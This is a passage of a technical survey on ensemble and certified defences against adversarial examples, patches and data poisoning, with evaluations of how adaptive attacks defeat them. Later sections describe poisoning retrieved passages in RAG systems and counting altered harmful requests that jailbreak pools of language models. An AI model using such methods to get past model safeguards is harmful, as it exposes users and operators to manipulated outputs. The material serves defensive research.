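The fraction under the root is the formula for the effective number of votes, with c in place of the correlation between errors. If the weights are perpendicular, the attacker needs a change of 1.73m against three members and 3m against nine. If c is 0.5, the figures are 1.22m and 1.34m, and adding more members never raises the required change above 1.41m.

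### Adding weak defences together

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one against an adaptive attacker. They tested three combinations that had looked good against static attackers, who don't know about the defence, or seemed likely to help:

- Feature squeezing runs one classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.
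- An ensemble of specialists combines a general classifier with others that each handle only some of the classes, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- The third system rejects an image if any of three separately invented detectors objects to it.

The table gives the average length of the change that the adaptive attack needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Defence | Images | Undefended | Combined defence |
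|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The attack succeeded on every image tested. Squeezing made the digit classifier more than three times harder to fool, but most of that gain came from colour reduction, which alone forced the attacker to make a change of 3.86. On CIFAR-10, the combination was easier to fool than colour reduction alone.

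To attack the three-detector system, He and colleagues adapted their method to treat the detectors and classifier as a single network. The system rejects an image when the highest of the three detector scores is too high, so they treated that score as the output of one detector and added "adversarial" to the classifier as an extra class. Attacks made on either of two detectors also fooled the third more than 90% of the time, which shows that the detectors shared weaknesses.

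Later work on security software reached a similar conclusion. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) ran 15 attacks on 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions, and found that ordinary ensembles were not reliably more robust than single models against adaptive attackers.

### How a weak test comes to look like robustness

A gradient attack can fail because no harmful change exists within the limit, or because one exists and the gradient doesn't lead to it. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may include a step, such as rounding, that has no correct gradient. It may act at random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or it may pass the image through a network many times, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

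Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks, trained on ballot images, whose outputs had such high confidence that numerical rounding turned their gradients into zeros. A standard attack then had no gradient to follow, so the networks looked robust.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tests a defence that compresses each image before classifying it. The system classified 78.8% of images correctly under a white-box attack but only 48.8% under a black-box attack, which uses less information. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this pattern as a strong sign of masking. When the attacker replaced the compression step with a network that imitates it and has usable gradients, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

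Such defences have a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on masked gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then circumvented thirteen more, including the diversity-training method ADP, although most of their developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

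No simple test rules out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask their gradients without showing the five typical symptoms. Researchers often look for these symptoms and conclude that a defence without them is sound.

### Randomized ensembles

A randomized ensemble keeps several networks and picks one at random for each input, so it takes no more computation to run than a single network. Early tests suggested that this added about 15 points of robust accuracy. The tests seemed properly adaptive because they attacked the members' average loss, weighted by each member's chance of selection. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that attacking this average can give misleading results.

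A system might pick with equal probability between two linear members, which have perpendicular weights of length 1 and a margin of m each. An attacker who can change the input by a length of 1.2m can fool one member by aiming the whole change at it, which lowers the system's accuracy to 50%. The averaged gradient, however, points halfway between the two members. A change in that direction reduces each member's margin by only 1.2m/√2, or about 0.85m, and fools neither. The test therefore gives a robust accuracy of 100% when the correct figure is 50%.

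Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that targets an ensemble's members one at a time and keeps each change to the input only if it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate. They tested it on pairs of networks in which the first had ordinary adversarial training and the second had trained on attacks against the first. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Data | First network alone | Pair, averaged attack | Pair, fitted attack |
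|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The actual result was a loss of about 5 points, despite an apparent gain of 11 to 15. The best policy was to use the first network every time.

More computation did not fix the weak attack. Starting it from ten random points and keeping the best result raised the measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.1% to 63.0%. The attack got better at increasing the average loss, which was the wrong target. A tester therefore has to check what an attack optimises as well as whether it has finished.

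Diversity training had the same problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomized ensemble from three networks trained for diversity with DVERGE, each of which resisted attacks on the others about 87% of the time. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under the averaged attack and 14.9% under the fitted attack.

### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. Its members are layers of a single network. The network receives several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions, and a small classifier reads a prediction from each of many layers. A combining rule called CrossMax then works as follows:

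1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, output the third-highest of the resulting scores.

Like a median, the rule keeps one overconfident layer from determining the answer. The developers reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also argued that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. When they let an attack change a blank image without limit until the network classified it as a cat, the image acquired cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients carried real information.

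In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the system from its published code and tested it with increasingly careful attacks. The table gives their corrected results for 100 images and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard suite | 61.8% | 47.9% |
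| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more computation and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Taking the better of this attack and a second one for each image brought the figures down to 10.9% and 13.6%.

Replacing CrossMax with a plain mean made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Images that fool the copy that uses the mean often fool the real system too, so the attacker never has to attack CrossMax directly. CrossMax probably masks gradients because its output for a class depends on only a few layers' scores at a time. A combining rule that tolerates a broken member can therefore make an attack test less reliable.

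Averaging over randomness helped here, although it had misled testers of randomized ensembles. In this defence, random noise obscures a single underlying function, which averaging recovers. A randomized ensemble contains separate networks, and their average may behave like none of them. No fixed procedure therefore counts as an adaptive attack on every defence.

Zhang and colleagues point to two existing checks that would have exposed the problem. The first plots the loss around an image, which here showed a surface full of spikes where a gradient method would get stuck. The second tests the attack by retraining the last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then measuring how many of these examples the attack finds. The attack used in the original evaluation found only 60%.

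The retest needed correcting too. Its first version, from November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's image, not from the original, so the total change could reach 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged and corrected the bug. They now recommend saving the attacked images and scoring them with a separate program.

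Fort also measured just over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers. He described this figure as preliminary, and it is still less than half of the original 48%. His other objection is that some successful attacks change what people see. A lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the network that an altered house was a road. This is a fair point about individual images, but two pictures shown at a lecture are too few to estimate how many of the failures should be excused for this reason.

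### What newer tests add

*DRIFT* (2025) proposes a defence that passes images through a set of filters, and reports about 60% accuracy on one network under its developers' own adaptive attacks. Two older defences that transform the image fell below 10% in the same tests. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, half the usual limit for small images. The result is promising, but the record of earlier defences is a reason to wait until someone else has attacked this one.

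Some developers now make narrower claims about robustness. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claim to attacks that transfer from another model, and describes an attacker who fully adapts to the defence as an open challenge. Builders can then see which attackers the system can be expected to resist.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), only adversarial training and defences with proofs, which the next section covers, still stand up to adaptive attacks. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, becomes harder with larger models, and doesn't protect against kinds of attack left out of the training.

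AutoAttack, the standard suite, is adequate for some defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran an ensemble of 17 attacks on top-ranked defended models for CIFAR-10 and found their robustness within 1 point of AutoAttack's figure. But AutoAttack's figure for Ensemble Everything Everywhere was wrong by 50 points. A good AutoAttack score is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness for an adversarially trained network than for a system with random steps or an unusual combining rule.

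Retesting may also become cheaper. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark of whether language models can break published image defences without human help.

### Three networks reading traffic signs

The traffic-sign system described at the start of the report was supposed to stay reliable under attack. It combines AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network, with the newer VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tested it on about 6,300 German signs with ten-step projected gradient descent. Severe errors are those that could cause a serious accident, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80.

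| System | Clean | Attack, limit 0.03 | Attack, limit 0.05 | Severe errors at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 51.3% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 51.1% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 62 |
| Mean of probabilities | 98.3% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted mean | 98.4% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 48 |

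The paper compares the votes with AlexNet, the weakest member, and on that comparison the weighted mean gains 15 points at the smaller limit. Compared with VGG16, the member that performs best under attack, it gains about 5 points.

Even 5 points may be an overestimate, because the paper doesn't state which model's gradients produced the attacked images used to test the votes. On clean images, the weighted vote matches EfficientNetB0 exactly in accuracy and in the number of errors at each level of severity. This happens when one member holds more than half of the total weight, and EfficientNetB0 held 57% in the paper's first experiment. If the weights stayed the same under attack, the weighted vote would still have matched EfficientNetB0 on the same images. It scored 60.7% while EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.5%, so if the weights didn't change, the two results must come from different attacked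 images.

The most likely explanation is that the votes were tested on images made against AlexNet, the only single network listed beside them in the paper's results. If so, the 60.7% is EfficientNetB0's score on those same images, and the weighted mean beat it by only 1.5 points and reduced severe errors from 62 to 48. The ensemble would also have been tested only against a transfer attack from its weakest member.

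Two other details suggest that the test was weak. Raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered each network's accuracy by 4 to 6 points but did not lower the votes' accuracy, whereas an attack aimed at the votes should normally do more damage when the limit is higher. All three networks also kept about half of their accuracy without any defence, although Dbouk and Shanbhag note that iterative attacks can fool undefended networks on every test image.

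The majority vote made 338 severe errors, far more than VGG16 or EfficientNetB0 alone. When all three networks disagreed, it used AlexNet's answer, and an attack makes such disagreements common. Anyone who builds a vote should therefore choose its fallback with attacks in mind. An unweighted mean reduced the number of severe errors to 66, and adding the safety weights removed only 18 more.

On a second set of signs, at a limit of 0.03, the majority vote scored 91.0%, below the best member's 92.1%, and the weighted mean scored 93.1%. The paper describes no attack on the combined output for either set, so its results don't show how well the ensemble withstands an attacker who targets the whole system.

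### How many attacks defeat a whole pool

To defeat an ensemble, an attacker needs a single altered input that defeats its combined output. When many products each run their own model, the attacker can use several inputs, and the more it takes to defeat the models, the more diverse they are. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure called systemic adversarial robustness. For one original input, it is the smallest number of altered versions that together defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. A model counts as defeated if at least one version works on it.

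In a pool of eight, the measure is 1/8 if a single version defeats every model, and 1 if defeating each model takes a different version. It is also 1 if no set of versions reaches the chosen share. Two pools can have very different scores even if their members are equally robust.

Finding the smallest number of versions exactly is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a version that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat. This can overcount the versions needed. Suppose one version defeats models 1 to 3, another defeats 4 to 6, and a third defeats 2 to 5. The search picks the third version first because it defeats four models. It may then need the other two as well, although those two alone would have been enough. With a perfect search at each step, the count for eight models could be at most about 3.1 times too high. Real searches also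 miss attacks, and nobody can put a general limit on how many. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, and a pool may be easier to defeat than its score indicates.

They used the measure to study distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. They counted how many altered versions of a harmful request it took to get a harmful answer from every model in a pool of language models. Then they trained every model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and later on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6 as well. The table gives averages over 100 requests.

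| Pool | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Part of such a fall could come from each model becoming easier to attack, not from more shared weaknesses. Results from a pool of ten small models help separate the two effects. After the models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the pool's systemic robustness, measured for 85% of the models, fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%. This suggests that the models came to share more weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that the common teacher was the cause. Training each model on a different teacher's outputs might also have lowered systemic robustness.

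Diversity helped on this measure. Among pools of 20 networks that read handwritten digits, an attacker needed more attacks against the pool that mixed architectures and training methods than against one whose networks differed only in their starting weights.

If the models vote, the number of altered versions of a request needed to defeat half of them is more relevant. That number averaged 1.2 in the original six-model pool. For many requests, one altered version defeated at least half the models, so a vote on whether to refuse would have been tied at best, even before the models had shared a teacher.

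### Judging a claim of robustness

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for such tests in 2019. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) picks out three of its points: use adaptive attacks, use several different kinds, and verify that they have converged. Ensembles need a few more. Someone reading a claim, or preparing one, can go through these questions:

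1. Did the attack target the combined output? It should take account of every member, the combining rule and any detector or random step. If the rule has no useful gradient, the tester should attack a smooth substitute, then score the images on the real system.
2. Was the attack aimed at the right quantity? For a randomized ensemble, that is the system's accuracy, which can stay high while the average loss rises.
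3. Did it converge? Accuracy should stop falling as the tester adds steps, restarts and random draws. It should fall further when the limit rises, and a very large limit should bring it close to zero.
4. Did attacks that use less information do worse? If a black-box attack, or one made on a single member, beats the white-box attack on the whole ensemble, the white-box result is too optimistic.
5. Can the attack find adversarial examples that are known to exist? The retrained last layer provides a test. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) also describes a public ranking of attack programs by how reliably and efficiently they find small harmful changes.
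6. Did a separate program check the size of every change? A bug can make a defence look weaker than it is, as well as stronger.
7. Is the baseline the best member, under an equally strong attack of its own? If the members had adversarial training, the comparison should include one such network used alone. Without this comparison, a randomized pair that loses 5 points can pass for one that gains 15.

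## Guarantees from limiting how many members an attack can reach

Passing an attack test shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. Against some threats, a builder can get a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. Redundancy can supply one if a single corrupted item can affect only one member, or a known number of them, because the builder can then prove the guarantee by counting votes.

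Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, used this idea against poisoned training data. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. Assign each training item to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the item itself. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
2. Train one member on each group, separately from the others.
3. Run all k members on the new input and output the class with the most votes. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

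The group an item is assigned to must depend only on the item itself. If the builder assigned items to groups in turn, one extra item at the start would push every later item into a different group and change every member. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix the random seed, which ensures that an unchanged group always produces the same member.

### From a vote to a certificate

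Suppose 50 members vote 35 to 15. Adding or removing one training item changes one group, and so at most one member. The proof assumes the worst, that this member switches from the winner to the runner-up, which makes the vote 34 to 16. Each poisoned item therefore cuts the lead by at most two, and ten of them can bring the vote to 25 to 25. The answer survives ten if the original winner wins ties, and nine if the runner-up does. For n₁ votes against n₂, the number of changes it survives is

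(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. With several classes, the smallest result over all the rivals counts.

Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another, possibly in a different group. Ten changes therefore amount to only five altered images. Even a unanimous vote of 50 members survives at most 25 changes.

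Unlike the 97.2% calculation for three independent members, this proof needs no assumption about how members' failures coincide. Similar members help, because the certificate grows as more of them agree. The proof also applies to a training set that may already be poisoned. If no ten changes to that set could alter the vote, and the attacker made at most ten, the clean data would have given the same answer.

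The argument extends to data whose items depend on one another, such as the nodes and links of a network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) requires that no item an attacker might change affects how another is grouped. If one item can reach d members, it can cut the winning class's vote lead by up to 2d.

A certificate of this kind doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the members can agree on a wrong one. It also doesn't cover adversarial examples, since every member receives the altered input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that DPA protects against backdoors as long as the trigger pattern would not fool the system without the poisoned training data. If all the members start from the same pretrained network, poison in that network's training data reaches all of them,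 so the vote count gives no guarantee against it.

### What members lose by seeing less data

Each member learns from only 1/k of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of changes that can be made with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Members | Images per member | One member's accuracy | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
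|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Going from 50 members to 1,000 raises the highest possible certificate from 25 to 500, but the members, each trained on fewer images, become too weak to agree. Even the best result covers changes to only nine of the 50,000 training images, and the vote's clean accuracy is far below the roughly 94% that ordinary CIFAR-10 ensembles reached in earlier sections. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 members trained on about 20 images each, the predictions for half of the test digits were guaranteed to withstand 509 changes to the training data, and clean accuracy was 93.4%.

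If the attacker can change labels but not images, every member can first learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided among the members. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 members trained this way was 89.0% accurate, and its predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to hold against up to 392 changed labels.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a conjecture which implies that DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its members use the most data-efficient learning method. If so, improving the members matters more than improving how their votes are combined. A constant-factor gain can still be worthwhile, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained larger certificates by reusing each training item in several members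 according to a fixed pattern.

Dropping the assumption that one poisoned item is enough to control a member also enlarges the certificate. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many changed labels it would take to switch each member, then find the fewest that would overturn the vote. Suppose five members vote 4 to 1 on a two-class task, so the attacker has to switch two of the four. If we assume that one changed label can switch a member, the answer is guaranteed to survive only one change. But if switching any member takes 20 changed labels, the attacker needs 40, and the answer survives 39.

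On CIFAR-10, ten members analysed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more changed labels, for the median test image, than 1,000 members did under the plain count. A builder may therefore not need to split the data into so many parts. The result covers only changed labels, though, and the main experiments use idealised networks of infinite width, for which the calculation is exact. For networks of ordinary size, Mohgaonkar and colleagues have to use looser bounds.

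Researchers have also applied the method to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits a set of human preference judgements among 20 members, which then vote on each token (a word or part of one). When an attacker manipulated 10% of the judgements to make the model mention a chosen name, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time on a single model and 1.5% of the time on the ensemble. These rates are test results rather than guarantees, because a plain vote of 20 can certify robustness to at most ten poisoned items, and a tenth of a preference dataset is normally far more.

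### Patches on images

A sticker on a road sign can completely change a small part of the image but leaves the rest unchanged. The vote argument also applies here if each vote depends on only part of the image. The votes then usually come from one network run on different views of the image rather than from separately trained models.

An image 200 pixels wide can be cut into 200 overlapping vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide, with one starting at every pixel column and the last ones wrapping around the edge. A patch 31 pixels wide touches 31 + 20 − 1 = 50 strips, so the attacker controls at most 50 of the 200 votes. The patch therefore cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 100 votes.

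Levine and Feizi proposed a defence of this type in 2020. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Levine and Feizi's defence has 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, for a patch that covers 2% of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system both classifies correctly and certifies. A narrow strip of an image rarely shows enough to identify the right one of ImageNet's thousand classes.

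PatchCleanser, from 2022, shows the network nearly everything and hides a little. It uses a set of masks placed so that any patch of the stated size lies completely under at least one of them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes its two rounds:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. If they differ, take each view that disagrees with the majority and add every mask in turn as a second one. If the view's answer stays the same throughout, output it. If no such view passes, output the majority's answer.

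The proof requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, which a tester can check. One first-round mask hides the patch, so that view gives the right answer, and if all the first-round views agree, their answer is right. A wrong answer can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. The view that already hides the patch always passes.

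On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against the same 2% patch. The same network without the defence had 84.8% clean accuracy, so here the defence lowered it by less than a point. But with 36 masks, checking every mask and every pair takes 36 + 630 = 666 runs of the network per image.

The guarantee also depends on how accurately the network classifies masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary networks that classify German traffic signs, and it certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the images. Training the networks on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Without this training, PatchCleanser lowered one network's accuracy under patch attacks from 76.1% to 72.8%, because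 the network misclassified the masked signs. With the training, accuracy was 80.9%. The attacks targeted the undefended network, so only the certified figures cover an attacker who knows the defence. The patches were added digitally, not stuck on real signs.

Lyu and colleagues report better ImageNet results for CertMask, with 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy. CertMask needs only one round of masks, placed so that exactly six of them hide any given patch. If the views disagree and some class has exactly six votes, the system outputs that class, assuming those six are the clean views.

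The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every position, but they do not prove that this voting rule is safe. Suppose six views are classified as "cat" and all the others as "truck". The picture could show a cat, with a patch that caused the "truck" results, or a truck, with a patch that caused the six "cat" results. A rule that uses only the counts gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The 75.5% should not count as a guarantee without a proof that no patch can produce such a vote.

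Some defences guarantee only a warning of a patch, without recovering the right answer. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), one such defence could certify almost every image it classified correctly. This approach suits systems where the warning can trigger a safe default.

PatchCleanser's certificates also apply to the clean image, which a tester has but a system in use may not. The system can classify a patched image correctly even when that image fails the check, so the operator can't tell that the answer was protected. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also reports a stricter figure, which counts an image only if its patched versions would pass too. All these guarantees no longer hold if the patch is larger than the stated size, and masks designed for one patch may not hide two.

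### Retrieved documents

Many systems based on language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search for relevant documents and answer from what they find. If the model reads ten passages together, one malicious passage can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and the system combines the answers.

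For multiple-choice questions the combining rule is a vote. A malicious passage that enters the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. The proof therefore ignores the tenth passage and counts the votes from the other nine. The attacker has one vote to add, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than one. (In DPA the lead had to be twice as large because the count still included the votes that the attacker could take away.)

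Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that occur in enough of the answers, and has the model answer again using only these keywords. A bad passage can raise each keyword's count by at most one, so an attacker can only control whether the few keywords near the threshold are kept. The certification procedure tries every combination of those keywords and checks that each resulting answer is right. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token across passages, where one passage can contribute at most 1 to each token's total.

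The table shows results, in percent, when one of ten passages is malicious. Each row comes from 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Task and model | Ordinary system, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Short answers about news, Mistral | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| Short answers to search queries, Llama 2 | 57 | 53 | 36 |

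Clean accuracy barely drops. The certified figures for short answers are much lower, but they are lower limits on accuracy under attack. When Xiang and colleagues ran two attacks on the system in the second row, it still answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy against a perfect attacker would therefore be between 38% and 72%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system, rather than ten times as long, because each run processes only one passage.

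A model that reads passages separately cannot combine them. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer and left questions that need facts from several passages to later work. In one case, reading passages in groups of three eliminated a 7-point loss of clean accuracy, but it also left fewer votes and weaker certificates. With five of the ten passages corrupted, the certified accuracy is zero. RobustRAG does not keep bad pages out of the search results, so a builder has to limit their number in some other way.

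*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) needs less computation and gives a different kind of guarantee. It maps small sets of passages to points, placing sets with similar meanings close together. It then finds the smallest ball that holds more than half of the points and gives the model a representation of the set at the ball's centre. If two of ten passages are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain no poisoned passage, which is a majority. Only 56 of the 120 possible sets of three are clean, which is less than half, so sets of three would be too large.

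With 20% of the passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of one dataset's questions correctly, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. These are again test results. The proof limits how far poison can move the point that represents the text, but even a small move could change the model's answer. RobustRAG's certificate covers the answer itself, which is what a user needs.

### Small changes that reach every member

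An attacker who makes a small change to every pixel alters every strip and every masked view, so every member receives an altered input. Counting votes then guarantees nothing, because the attack could change every vote.

Randomized smoothing gets a certificate from noise instead. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. An attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of that change. A short move leaves the new cloud mostly overlapping the old one, so it can't affect many of the answers. If the winning class has a share p of the noisy copies, a change of length δ can lower that share to no less than

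Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share stays above one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is called the certified radius. With σ at 0.25, the radius is 0.32 if 90% of the copies agree and 0.58 if 99% do. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a chosen high probability and not with certainty.

An ensemble can replace the single network that classifies the noisy copies. The guarantee still comes from the noise, but averaging the members' outputs makes them steadier. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* that averaging divides the variance caused by the noise by the effective number of votes, calculated here from the correlation between two members' responses to the noise. If the winner's lead over the runner-up is roughly normally distributed,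 the radius grows in proportion to the square root of the effective number of votes. With a correlation of 0.5, ten members give a radius 35% larger than a single member does.

In experiments by Horváth and colleagues, ensembles of three to ten networks that differed only in their random seeds had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. Smoothing already runs a network thousands of times per image, and an ensemble multiplies that by its number of members. To reduce the computation, they run a few members first and the full ensemble only if those disagree, and they stop sampling early on easy images.

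The most recent results come from *CEAR*, whose five networks each train with a different amount of noise. The table compares the CIFAR-10 results of CEAR's weighted version with those of a single smoothed network and SWEEN, an older smoothed ensemble. Accuracy at radius 0 is the smoothed system's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Noise σ | Radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
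| 0.25 | 0 | 76% | 77% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 49% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 42% | 43% | 47% |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 11% | 16% | 20% |

At a radius of 0.5 and the lower noise level, CEAR's certified accuracy is 12 points higher than a single network's, with no loss of clean accuracy, but it takes about five times as long to run. Most of that gain comes from using an ensemble at all, since SWEEN, another ensemble, achieves 9 of the 12 points. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers clean accuracy by about 30 points.

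These radii are small compared with the size of the attacks in earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by the usual limit of 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, CEAR certifies 10% of images and the single network 3%. The best adversarially trained ensemble described earlier kept 51.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at about the same limit, but there is no proof that its accuracy would hold against a better attack.

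### When valid certificates give an invalid one

A cascade tries several certified models in a fixed order and returns the answer and certificate of the first one that can certify its answer. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is valid.

Suppose the first model can't certify its answer for a road sign, and the second certifies "stop". The cascade outputs "stop" as certified. An attacker then changes the image slightly, within the limit, so that the first model certifies "yield". The cascade outputs "yield" without using the second model. The second model's certificate was true, since that model would still have answered "stop", but it didn't cover the cascade's choice of which model to use.

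Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this weakness and ran it on cascades that other researchers had published.

| Images and limit per pixel | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 58.0% | 65.5% | 9.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 58.2% |

On digits, a claimed gain of less than one point was actually a loss of more than 80 points. The paper's results are more mixed than its description of the cascades as almost always worse than their best member. The cascade's accuracy under attack was below the best member's certified accuracy in 7 of 15 tests and above it in the other 8, including all the CIFAR-10 tests. Those eight cascades may be better than their best members, but they have no valid certificates, and a stronger attack could lower their measured accuracy.

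A vote can combine certificates safely if it assumes the attacker controls every member without a certificate. The system certifies the winning class only if its certified votes outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. With three certified votes for "stop", one certified vote for "yield" and one uncertified vote, the answer is safe, because 3 is more than 1 + 1. If the "yield" vote and one of the "stop" votes lose their certificates, the system can no longer certify "stop", because 2 is less than 3.

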